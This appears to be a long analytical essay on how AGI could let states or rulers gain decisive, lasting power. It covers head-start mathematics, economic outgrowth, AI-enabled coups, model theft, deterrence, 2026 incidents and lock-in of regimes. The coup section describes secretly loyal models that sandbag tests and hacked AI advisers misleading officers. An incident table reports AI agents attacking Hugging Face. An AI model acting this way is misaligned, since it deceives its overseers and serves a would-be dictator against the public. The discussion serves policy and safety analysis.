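In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a state could lose the race to AGI and still be the first to build a dominant industrial economy. One reason is that it could clear land for factories, ignore union objections and divert electricity without waiting for a court. Ruzic similarly argues that authoritarian rule frees China from the democratic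 checks that slow Western weapons procurement. He also credits China's long-term industrial policy and the close links between its commercial and military technology.

The evidence for this is fairly thin, because China's decision-making is hard to observe and Ruzic has to infer how its system works from exercises, official documents and other outside signs. The fastest system he describes belongs to Ukraine, a democracy, which suggests that fear of defeat speeds up adoption more than dictatorship does. Authoritarian governments can also struggle to make their own offices cooperate. Chinese provinces were still avoiding sharing their health code data with the central government two years after the codes began.

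Authoritarian rulers may also get worse information. American officers kept praising the Apache and Shadow programme because the Army rewards people who persist and report success. Officials who could go to prison for reporting failure would presumably be even less honest. A ruler who fears a coup also has reason to keep the army and the police divided, which makes their systems harder to connect.

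AGI might increase authoritarian states' speed advantage over democracies, though. Today, both spend years on software, data and training. If AGI did most of that work in a few months, votes and lawsuits would make up a much larger share of the remaining delay, and an authoritarian ruler can avoid many of them.

### Which delays AI could remove

These are rough guesses at how long each kind of delay would last for one large police or military organisation:

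| Delay | Today | With plenty of AGI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, approvals and other paperwork | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Connecting systems and cleaning up data | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 4 months |
| Training staff | 3 weeks to a year | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Passing a law | 6 months to several years | about the same, or days by decree |
| Court cases | 3 months to several years | about the same, possibly longer |
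| Earning the trust of commanders | 1 to 5 years | 6 months to 2 years |
| Refusal by staff | no fixed limit | until machines can replace them |

AGI could do the first three jobs at the same time, so together they might take one to four months. The paperwork would still take a few weeks, because someone has to agree to sign it.

AGI could draft a law in minutes, but legislators would still have to vote for it. For over a decade, the US Air Force has wanted to retire its Global Hawk drone and spend the money on a better one, but Congress has repeatedly blocked this. They disagreed about the replacement, so better drafting wouldn't have helped.

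AGI might even make court cases take longer. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when both sides in a legal dispute become more productive, they may escalate the fight. An opponent with AGI could challenge every clause of the constitutional AGI's mandate, and the government's AGI could answer every challenge, but human judges would still have to read the arguments. A government could let AI judges decide, but this would itself require a law and would probably provoke more lawsuits.

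Officers' trust in AI depends partly on their experience with it. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen, a warship captain postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. In May 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%, which might get weapons approved sooner but gives officers less reason to trust them.

Some delays come entirely from rules about who has to approve an action. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A ruler could change rules like these with a single order.

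How much these delays matter depends on which other steps hold up the schedule. In the hypothetical schedule, trials can't begin until the robots arrive in month 24, so the law could pass 14 months late without delaying anything. In the fastest version, which uses human police and existing data centres, the law could pass no more than two months late without causing a delay. If a court suspended the law for a year, that version would take 28 months instead of 18. Using AGI to link the records in one month instead of four would cut the 28 months to 25, still too slow to beat opponents who need 20.

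A ruler with emergency powers who had already connected the main databases might convert a handful of organisations to AGI in three to nine months, if most staff cooperated and the ruler accepted limited evidence that the AGI was reliable. A government that still had to win votes and obey judges might need two to five years to do the same. Converting a whole economy could easily take ten years or more. These figures are guesses and exclude the time needed to build robots or align the AGI.

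Delays caused by staff refusing to do the work are the hardest to estimate. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven. Google decided not to renew the contract, and it kept a ban on AI for weapons until 2025. If those employees' jobs had been easy to automate, Google could have replaced them and kept the contract. AGI could take over from a clerk or programmer within days, but it can't replace a soldier who refuses to guard a building until a robot can do the job. Until then, a ruler has to persuade the soldier or find another one.

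## Whether an early lead could become decisive before others respond

A ruler who has to win over soldiers or wait for robots gives everyone else time to act. How much others can do in that time depends partly on how far behind they are. The first country or company to build AGI might be only months ahead of the next. Some researchers think that could be enough for a decisive advantage, one large enough to overcome all opposition combined.

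### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries follow the same path of growth, but one is L years ahead. If whatever is growing doubles every T years, the leader has 2^(L/T) times as much of it as the follower:

| Head start | Doubles every four years | Doubles every year | Doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.06 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.19 times | 2 times | 8 times |
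| 2 years | 1.41 times | 4 times | 64 times |

If the number of robots doubles about once a year, as some estimates for an automated economy suggest, a country four months ahead of its rival would have about 26% more of them. That would help in a war but wouldn't decide it.

While T stays constant, the ratio does too, because both countries double at the same rate. If growth accelerates, the leader reaches each faster stage first, so the ratio grows even though the follower is still only L years behind.

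AI progress could accelerate a lot, which would make a lead of a few months much larger. Suppose effective compute, which counts better software as well as more chips, normally grows tenfold a year. A four-month lead then means having about 2.2 times as much effective compute as the next developer. If three years of progress fit into one, those four months contain a whole year of progress, and the lead means 10 times as much. If ten years of progress fit into one, it means 10^(10/3), or about 2,000, times as much.

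But a gap like that can close as quickly as it opened. Suppose the burst of progress lasts a year and then the old pace returns. Four months after the leader's burst ends, a follower finishes the same burst and reaches the level the leader had reached by the end of its own. By then the leader is ahead by a factor of only 2.2. The leader would have to use its 2,000-fold lead within those four months, or stop the follower from catching up, to gain anything lasting from it.

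### Why effective compute isn't military power

A 2,000-fold lead in effective compute equals a little over three years of progress at the normal pace, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. That gap would not have enabled an army with ChatGPT to defeat an equally strong army with GPT-2. The same gap could matter far more between two AIs that can both plan a war, but the size of the compute lead is not enough to determine how much more.

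An early lead in AI certainly doesn't give the leader 2,000 times as many drones. The leader's AI might design a much better drone in a week, but building a new factory to produce it could take six to nine months, even in China. A follower four months behind could have AI that could design drones equally well before the leader's first new drone left the factory.

A short lead would be most useful for attacks that consist mostly of thinking, such as breaking into an enemy's computers. It might also matter if existing factories could produce a new weapon. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that one AI project could put more thought into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in ten years. Some of that thought would presumably go into finding weapons that are quick to make.

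### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, because even a small lead could soon grow into a decisive one. He doesn't treat this as certain. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), he also lists "not much" among the possible outcomes after AGI, meaning that AI progress runs into bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up.

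Davidson considers how a country could get a decisive advantage without attacking anyone in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grow at the same steady rate, it always will be. But once machines can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output. Growth might then accelerate, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

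Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Here is what happens to two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1 if k is 0.05 and they neither trade nor copy each other:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
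| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 101 |

The formula gives infinite output in year ten, so it must stop applying before then. Still, it shows why a follower might respond too late. The gap grows only from twofold to threefold in the first five years, and most of the widening comes in the last year.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, and Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

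No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country whose economy doubled every year could make up that loss in under two years, so its leaders might accept the loss. They could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

Davidson has more trouble answering the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their AI's work to places with factories, miners and raw materials, most of which are abroad. For example, an American AI might teach workers in German factories to build robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales.

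Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version of this is a US-led alliance that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The members would have some reason to hesitate, because if 51 equal partners can leave 49 others behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

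### How long it takes a lead to grow

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower who differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead fades in about a fifth of 4,000 simulations, while in about half the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

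The length of the head start matters much less than whether being ahead in AI helps a country get further ahead. Simulations with that kind of feedback produce 96% of the 100-fold gaps. By comparison, when investment responds quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raises the share of simulations with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%.

These shares aren't probabilities, though. Sytsma chose very wide ranges for the inputs because nobody knows the true values. The yearly rate at which a technology gap widens or closes by itself is spread evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so five eighths of the simulations assume that the gap widens by itself. Someone who expected copying to be easy would choose a different range and get far fewer runaway leads.

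A lead can also grow without an intelligence explosion, if using AI widely generates data that improves it. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

βρ > λₓλ_z

β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology widens its use. The two λs are the rates at which the technology gap and the gap in use would otherwise close. If both gaps would otherwise close by about 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so 0.3 each for β and ρ would be enough. However, only two simulations reached a 100-fold gap through this process alone, because the leader usually ran short of hardware.

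Even with an intelligence explosion, the 100-fold gap takes about ten years to appear on average. That's a long time for a ruler to keep control at home and avoid a war, and the follower can act long before the gap gets that large. But Sytsma finds that if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, even the toughest controls on chips and supply chains prevent a 100-fold gap in only 12% of cases with an intelligence explosion, compared with 93% without one.

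A huge income wouldn't necessarily let the leader give orders to other countries. Sytsma leaves open how economic dominance would turn into military or political dominance.

### Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with MacAskill well before these estimates, pointing out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality alone doesn't let a mind take over the world. Biologists used to think bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete constantly. Firms, cities and nations can also outlive everyone in them, yet their values change.

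Hanson thinks the takeover MacAskill describes requires "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity. He doubts this will happen, partly because he thinks progress usually comes from many small improvements in many places. If he's right, a leader always needs ideas that other people have, and nobody gets far enough ahead to dictate to everyone.

Evidence on AI research since 2022 has made fast progress look more plausible, but it hasn't refuted Hanson. If several companies went through an intelligence explosion within months of one another, it could transform the world without giving any of them control of it.

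Hanson also worries that a central power strong enough to stop others from locking in their values could lock in its own. A coalition formed to stop a dangerous ruler could do the same, particularly if it gets exclusive control of the best AI.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025, gives dates for something close to foom. In the scenario, an American company automates coding in March 2027. Its AI matches the best human AI researchers by August, is far better than them by November, and is superintelligent by December. During 2028, AI directs the building of a robot economy. Kokotajlo and his coauthors have since revised their estimates of when such a sequence might begin, but a later start wouldn't by itself give opponents more time to respond once the sequence began.

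On that schedule, a rival four months behind would have AI as good as the best human researchers on the day the leader got superintelligence. But the leader would still have few robots, so it would need to persuade people, hack machines that others had built, or wait for factories to build more robots. The scenario is useful for checking whether a plan could work if events moved that fast, but it isn't evidence that they will.

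### Seizing a country from within

Someone who wants to rule one country doesn't need to outgrow the others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A plotter has to find enough people who will break the law, and any of them might talk. If 100 people know about a plot and each has a 3% chance of exposing it, the plot has only about a 5% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, the chance of it staying secret is 86%.

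AI staff would remove this protection if they obeyed one person. A head of state could openly demand loyal AI, using their legal command of the army as an excuse. A company's chief executive could order AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could do the same to its successors. By the time the army bought one of these models, there might be no human who knew about its loyalty.

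Not every part of a coup needs robots:

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Find legal loopholes and plan the campaign | AI advisers |
| Win elections with targeted messages | AI advisers and access to voters |
| Watch opponents and prosecute them selectively | data, AI and compliant prosecutors |
| Replace officials who might refuse | AI with access to government systems |
| Persuade officers that the coup has already won | control of their communications or AI advisers |
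| Occupy buildings and stop crowds | loyal soldiers or robots |

*AI-enabled coups* describes a scenario in which plotters hack the AI that most officers rely on for strategic advice. The AI then tells them all at once that the army supports the coup and that resistance is pointless. Officers who would otherwise have resisted may not do so if they think no one will join them.

A few battalions have sometimes been enough for the final seizure of power, as long as the rest of the army stayed out. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, all without AGI, so a plotter with some loyal soldiers could start before robots were ready. Once in power, the plotter could replace even those soldiers with machines.

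Opponents might also start responding late. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests. Outsiders might think the lead was four months when it was really a year.

That is a good reason to prepare the response beforehand. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. They also recommend training AI to refuse to help with one. Such a rule works without anyone having to react in time, but it has to be in place before the AI is built, and a popular leader might still get it repealed in a crisis.

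### Copying and stealing the leader's AI

Rivals can copy a leading company's advances without hacking it. In 2026, the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Davidson gives the example of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI made similar models much easier to build just by announcing o1 with a graph showing that it did better with more computing time. Selling access to an AI also gives competitors output they can use to train their own models.

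Copying the leader might stop working when it mattered most, because a company that kept its best model to itself would give competitors nothing to imitate. A commenter replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would also fall sharply once AIs replaced the human researchers, because no humans would know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

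The commenter may be right about research secrets, but somebody would still have to run the power supply, deliver the chips and guard the building. A company that wanted to make money or build weapons would also have to let its AI work with people outside the company. The four-month lag is therefore a guide to how fast rivals can copy products, but they might take much longer to catch up with a secret project.

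A rival could close the gap faster by stealing the leader's model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying would take about nine days, giving security staff more chance to notice. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the leading American model in February 2027, before the fastest progress begins.

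A thief also needs enough chips to run a stolen model, and the model soon goes out of date. If ten years of progress were happening each year, a model stolen four months ago would be behind by a factor of about 2,000 in effective compute, unless the thief had used it to make equally fast progress. Theft would therefore help China much more than it would help a country with few data centres.

### Sabotage and nuclear weapons

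Rivals who can't catch up might try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would disable that state's AI project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and escalate to bombing data centres. Since every state would know this, none could safely try to dominate the others.

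Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, but a threat to attack them works only if rivals know when to carry it out. In a software intelligence explosion, a data centre and its electricity use could look the same while the AI inside improved a thousandfold.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long ambiguous period before AGI, when states are most likely to miscalculate. A government could, out of fear, bomb a project that was nowhere near dominance, or it could wait for proof until it was too late to respond. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that racing encourages developers to cut corners and could end in a catastrophic accident or violent conflict.

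Nuclear weapons are a better guarantee against conquest. Suppose a country has 200 warheads that would survive a surprise attack, and the AI leader builds defences that have a 99% chance of stopping each one. On average, two would get through, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be only 13%. If the defences were 99.99% reliable, that chance would rise to 98%, but testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure to be reasonably confident of 99.99% reliability. The leader could instead try to find every submarine or disable the launch systems, but it couldn't be sure either approach had worked until it was too late to back out.

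A lead of a few months probably wouldn't let anyone safely conquer a major nuclear power. That could change after years of accelerating growth, if the leader had vastly more sensors and interceptors.

Deterrence does much less against a ruler who only wants to dominate one country. No government is likely to start a nuclear war because another has automated its police. If the ruler has nuclear weapons, those weapons also discourage foreign intervention. Nuclear weapons could therefore make lock-in within one country more secure, even though they slow global lock-in.

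### The lead the United States didn't use

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Some people wanted to use that time, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The American government proposed international control but didn't go to war for it, and in 1948 the Soviet Union felt safe enough to blockade West Berlin.

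One reason is that the lead was much smaller in practice than on paper. In mid-1946 the United States had only about ten bombs, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in the middle of Europe. Most Americans also did not want to start another world war. The lead was also shorter than it seemed. Soviet spies had obtained the plans of the Nagasaki bomb, and when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most likely date.

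The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to take over the world. This counts against the assumption that whoever gets a powerful new technology first will use it to rule everyone else. But it's only one case, and AGI differs in ways that favour the leader. AGI could help design its successors, work in factories and advise a leader on how to win, none of which atomic bombs could do. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce would also have less need to ask a tired population to fight.

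### How fast people responded in 2026

The year's incidents give some idea of how long it takes to notice that AI is doing something dangerous and to act on it:

| Event in 2026 | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents begin attacking Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | 5 days |
| The same attack | OpenAI traces it to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| The same attack | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training, 18 August | 38 days |
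| Breach of a Medicare portal, 18 June | the government receives a report, 10 September | 84 days |
| Release of Claude Fable 5, 9 June | the US government restricts it and Anthropic switches it off, 12 June | 3 days |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so it was over before the public heard about it. OpenAI took four more days to find out that its own agents were responsible, though it had their records and good reason to look. The 38 days are an upper limit on how long the decision to pause took, because the pause began before it was announced.

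The US government took twelve weeks to learn of a breach of the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance programme mainly for older people. If a ruler's AI were quietly gaining access to police or army systems, a similar delay could use up much of opponents' time to respond.

Officials restricted Fable 5 much faster because they already had the legal power to act and needed only one company to obey. The contrast suggests that noticing a problem and deciding who is responsible may take longer than switching off an AI.

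None of these cases involved a government trying to entrench itself. Such a government would hide its plans better and fight any attempt to stop it, which would slow the response. But people would have more reason to hurry if they feared a dictatorship than if they were dealing with one company's agents. They could also use AI to search for signs of a plot and plan a response.

Legislatures might be the slowest to respond. In the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warns that AI could compress decades of technological development into a few years and leave democratic institutions unable to adapt. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a parliament that needed a year to pass a law would fall behind by what is now ten years of change.

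The speeds of the main responses might look something like this:

| Response | Time to take effect | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Order a company to switch off its AI | hours to weeks | the company or its government refuses |
| Bomb a data centre | hours, after weeks or months of deciding | fear of war |
| Sabotage a project through its computers | days to months | no access, or good security |
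| Steal the AI and start using it | weeks to months | good security, or too few chips |
| Copy the AI independently | 4 to 12 months | secrecy, or faster progress by the leader |
| Agree on limits and verify them | 1 to 5 years | distrust, or no way to inspect |

These figures are guesses, except for the lower figure for copying. Each time is measured from when someone notices the problem, so any delay in noticing it adds to every row.

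### Trying to agree on a slower pace

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace frontier AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would take place by November.

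The US and China announced talks on AI but couldn't agree on what to call them. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The two announcements are otherwise nearly the same. A shared channel could save days after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because one government could ask the other directly whether it was responsible. It would help less if the other government was behind the attack and denied it.

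By November, the plans were a little more specific. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US and China would share methods for testing AI. This could matter later because countries can't enforce a limit on dangerous AI unless they agree on how to measure the danger.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both countries kept to this, neither could hand its army over to AGI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the promise doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The promise also leaves open whether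 a person has to make each decision or only approve what the AI recommends, and it might not cover the police.

The United States and China remained rivals throughout. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States had tightened its chip restrictions only days before the summit, and China was threatening to retaliate. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In two months, the leaders had gone from agreeing to talk to making an unwritten promise, which is fast for diplomacy but slow compared with AI progress in *AI 2027*. Neither country had accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI.

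People in the United States disagree about whether to restrict AI development. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine humanity staying in control of an AI 1,000 times smarter than people. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. Trump says AI needs watching but opposes anything that would "control or stifle" it.

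Pausing alone uses up a lead. A country that is four months ahead and pauses for six ends up two months behind. It might still pause if it thought its own AI was about to become dangerous. But a government that feared its rival more than its AI would want the rival to pause too, with inspectors in the rival's data centres to confirm that it had.

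## How temporary control could become permanent

A ruler could make temporary control permanent by using a short-lived advantage to build a longer-lasting one before the first one runs out. The first advantage might be a lead of a few months, which soon disappears, or a loyal police force, which may not still be loyal in five years.

In an example MacAskill wrote for Forethought, the leaders of a world government will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The name echoes "longevity escape velocity", the hope that medicine will add more than a year to life expectancy every year.

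Something similar could happen on a smaller scale within the first ten years. Loyal police with autonomous drones would only have to protect the ruler until a robot guard is ready, and that guard would only have to do so until factories have made enough robots to replace most police and soldiers.

### Starting with a few decades

Finnveden and colleagues give three reasons why an institution could begin with only moderate stability. It can spread its use of resources over time, at first using only enough to stay stable for a few decades. It can wait for better technology, since engineers would learn from less stable AI how to build more stable AI. And it can put off deciding what to lock in. A group whose members disagree about values could first make society stable in other ways, then spend centuries settling those disagreements.

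Putting off the choice of values could save a lot of time at the start. Otherwise a coalition would have to agree on a constitution before anyone could align an AGI to it, which can take years.

Leaders might also have legitimate reasons to want temporary security. MacAskill expects rapid progress to bring new dangers, such as biological weapons that many people could make, and surveillance would reduce some of them. Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would need unusual stability just to live out their natural lifespans. Much of the work, such as building a system to constantly check essential AIs, would be the same however long the institution was meant to last. A government that had built an institution to last a century might be able to make it last a thousand years with little extra work.

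MacAskill thinks leaders who have secured their power for a while would have little reason not to secure it for longer. Power helps them protect whatever they value, and giving it up might let a movement they consider evil take over. Their rule could therefore become permanent even if nobody planned that at the start.

### How fast the risk has to fall

Suppose a ruler who is still in power at the start of a period has a chance p of losing power during it, with p₁ for the first period, p₂ for the next and so on. The chance of surviving n periods is

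(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here are four versions of this in which the first period lasts ten years, each later one lasts twice as long as the one before, and the first carries a 10% risk:

| Periods | Total years | Yearly risk never falls | 10% risk in every period | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 310 | 4% | 59% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 | about 10,000 | almost 0 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
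| 20 | about 10 million | almost 0 | 12% | 69% | 81% |

A ruler's chance of surviving tends to zero if every period carries a 10% risk, but never falls below about 81% if the risk starts at 10% and halves each period. A ruler has some chance of lasting forever only if the risks of all the periods add up to a finite total. The halving risks add up to 20%. The risks in the column before it (10% divided by one, two, three and so on) have no finite total, so that ruler is certain to fall eventually, but still has about a two-thirds chance of surviving 30 periods, or about ten billion years. The risks in the first few periods therefore matter much more than whether the total is finite.

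Even a constant 10% risk per period is hard to achieve, because each period is twice as long as the one before. The tenth lasts 5,120 years, so the yearly risk has to fall from about 1 in 100 in the first period to about 1 in 50,000 in the tenth. If the risk per period is also to halve each time, the yearly risk has to fall fourfold from one period to the next.

The calculation also shows that the point of no return could come before anyone had finished building a permanent mechanism. With halving risks, a ruler who gets through the first ten years has a 90% chance of never losing power. A forecaster who dates lock-in from the day the chance of a reversal falls below one in ten would put it at the end of year ten. By then the ruler has secured only the next 20 years, and perhaps nobody has built anything that could last for a thousand. A ruler facing a constant 10% risk would look just as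 strong on that day but be certain to fall eventually. The difference depends on inventions and decisions that haven't been made yet, so people at the time probably couldn't tell which ruler they had.

MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to achieve lock-in escape velocity. He raises the possibility that the American founders did so, which would put the point of no return long before computers. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive, in modified form, for about 250 years. If the United States leads the world after AGI and builds its AI institutions on those values, those values could last far longer.

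### What happens when a dictator dies

Past dictatorships give some idea of which risks a ruler would have to reduce. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) looked at non-monarch autocrats who had ruled for at least 20 years and were in power at some time between 1992 and 2019. Among those whose rule ended, about 31% died in office, 24% left after revolts, and 10% were removed in coups.

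An immortal ruler, or an AGI that never ages, would not need a successor, but this may help a regime less than it seems, because most regimes survive their leader's death. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* describes a study of all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When leaders left in other ways, the figures were 43% and 32%. People who have done well under a dictator have good reason to agree on a replacement quickly. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016 after 25 years in charge, his prime minister took over smoothly, although the constitution named someone else.

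Comparing death with other exits understates how much a leader's death threatens the regime, because a successful revolution often removes both together. Regimes that survived the first year still had about a 3.3% chance of collapsing in each of the next four years. At that rate, their risk of collapse would be 29% per decade, nearly three times the 10% assumed in the table. Even fairly durable dictatorships have been far from lock-in escape velocity.

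Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, since most lose power long before they would die of old age. Ending ageing would help established rulers more. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that half of the personalist leaders (those who had concentrated power in their own hands) who were at least 65 and had ruled for at least 20 years died in office. If ageing ended and their other risks stayed the same, their expected remaining time in power would roughly double.

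However, a regime can survive while its values change. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) counts a regime as continuing when someone from the same leadership group takes over, even though the new leader may want very different things. China's Communist Party stayed in power after Mao died, but his successors brought back private business. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Avoiding succession might therefore help a ruler who wants to lock in particular values much more than a party that only wants to stay in power.

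Killing an autocrat has, on average, led to a lasting move towards democracy. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) found this by comparing successful assassinations with failed attempts between 1875 and 2004, because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. A medicine against ageing wouldn't prevent assassinations, but an AGI with copies in several places would be very hard to assassinate.

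### Loyal machines and missing rivals

Coups become less common the longer a ruler has been in office, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note, citing the political scientist Milan Svolik. The Soviet Union's leaders fit this pattern. Insiders removed Malenkov after about two years and Khrushchev after nine. Stalin ruled for 26 years and Brezhnev for 18, and both died in office.

Some of this apparent evidence for lock-in escape velocity may only reflect weak rulers losing power sooner. Suppose half of all new rulers have a constant 20% chance of losing power each year and the other half have a constant 2% chance. The average risk starts at 11%. After ten years most of the weak rulers have gone, so the average among those who remain is about 4%, although no ruler has become any safer. The same problem affects the finding that, of thirteen authoritarian leaders who got around their term limits between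 1992 and 2009, twelve either stayed for at least another decade or died in office. About half of the leaders who try to get around their limits fail, and those who succeed were probably stronger to begin with.

Machines could make a ruler safer by replacing the people who carry out coups. Replacing security forces could also help against revolts, since these forces often decide the outcome by refusing to protect the leader. Coups and revolts together account for about a third of departures among long-serving autocrats, and coups account for a larger share among newer ones. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. The copies would have no reason to plot against one another unless they shared his suspicion of the people around him.

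Automation would also have protected Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan, because AI officials built to serve him wouldn't have changed sides. He gave up the presidency in 2019 after 29 years, but stayed on as head of the Security Council and tried to keep control through the successor he had chosen, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. During large protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of the Security Council job too, and other powerful people rushed to declare their loyalty to Tokayev.

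Foreign rivals ended several regimes whose rulers expected them to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire fell to the Spanish and their local allies after about a century. Rivals can also weaken a regime by doing better. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Foreign occupation has rarely removed autocrats since the Cold War, so a ruler who wanted to control one country for only a few decades could perhaps ignore the threat. But even if invasions are rare, one becomes likely over thousands of years. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and MacAskill thinks the risk of conquest could also disappear if defence became much easier than attack. There has never been a world without rivals, so we have no data on one.

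New technology has upset old regimes as well. Finnveden and colleagues point out that farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and that the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Such surprises would end once people had invented everything important. AI might protect rulers sooner by helping them foresee problems. But the risk would fall most when invention ended, after the ruler had lived through the fastest technological change in history.

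### Four reasons it might not work

That burst of change could make the first ten years far more dangerous than assumed in the table. If technology advanced by a century in a decade, a ruler might also face a century of upheaval in that time. In that case, a risk that is normally 10% per decade would become about 65%.

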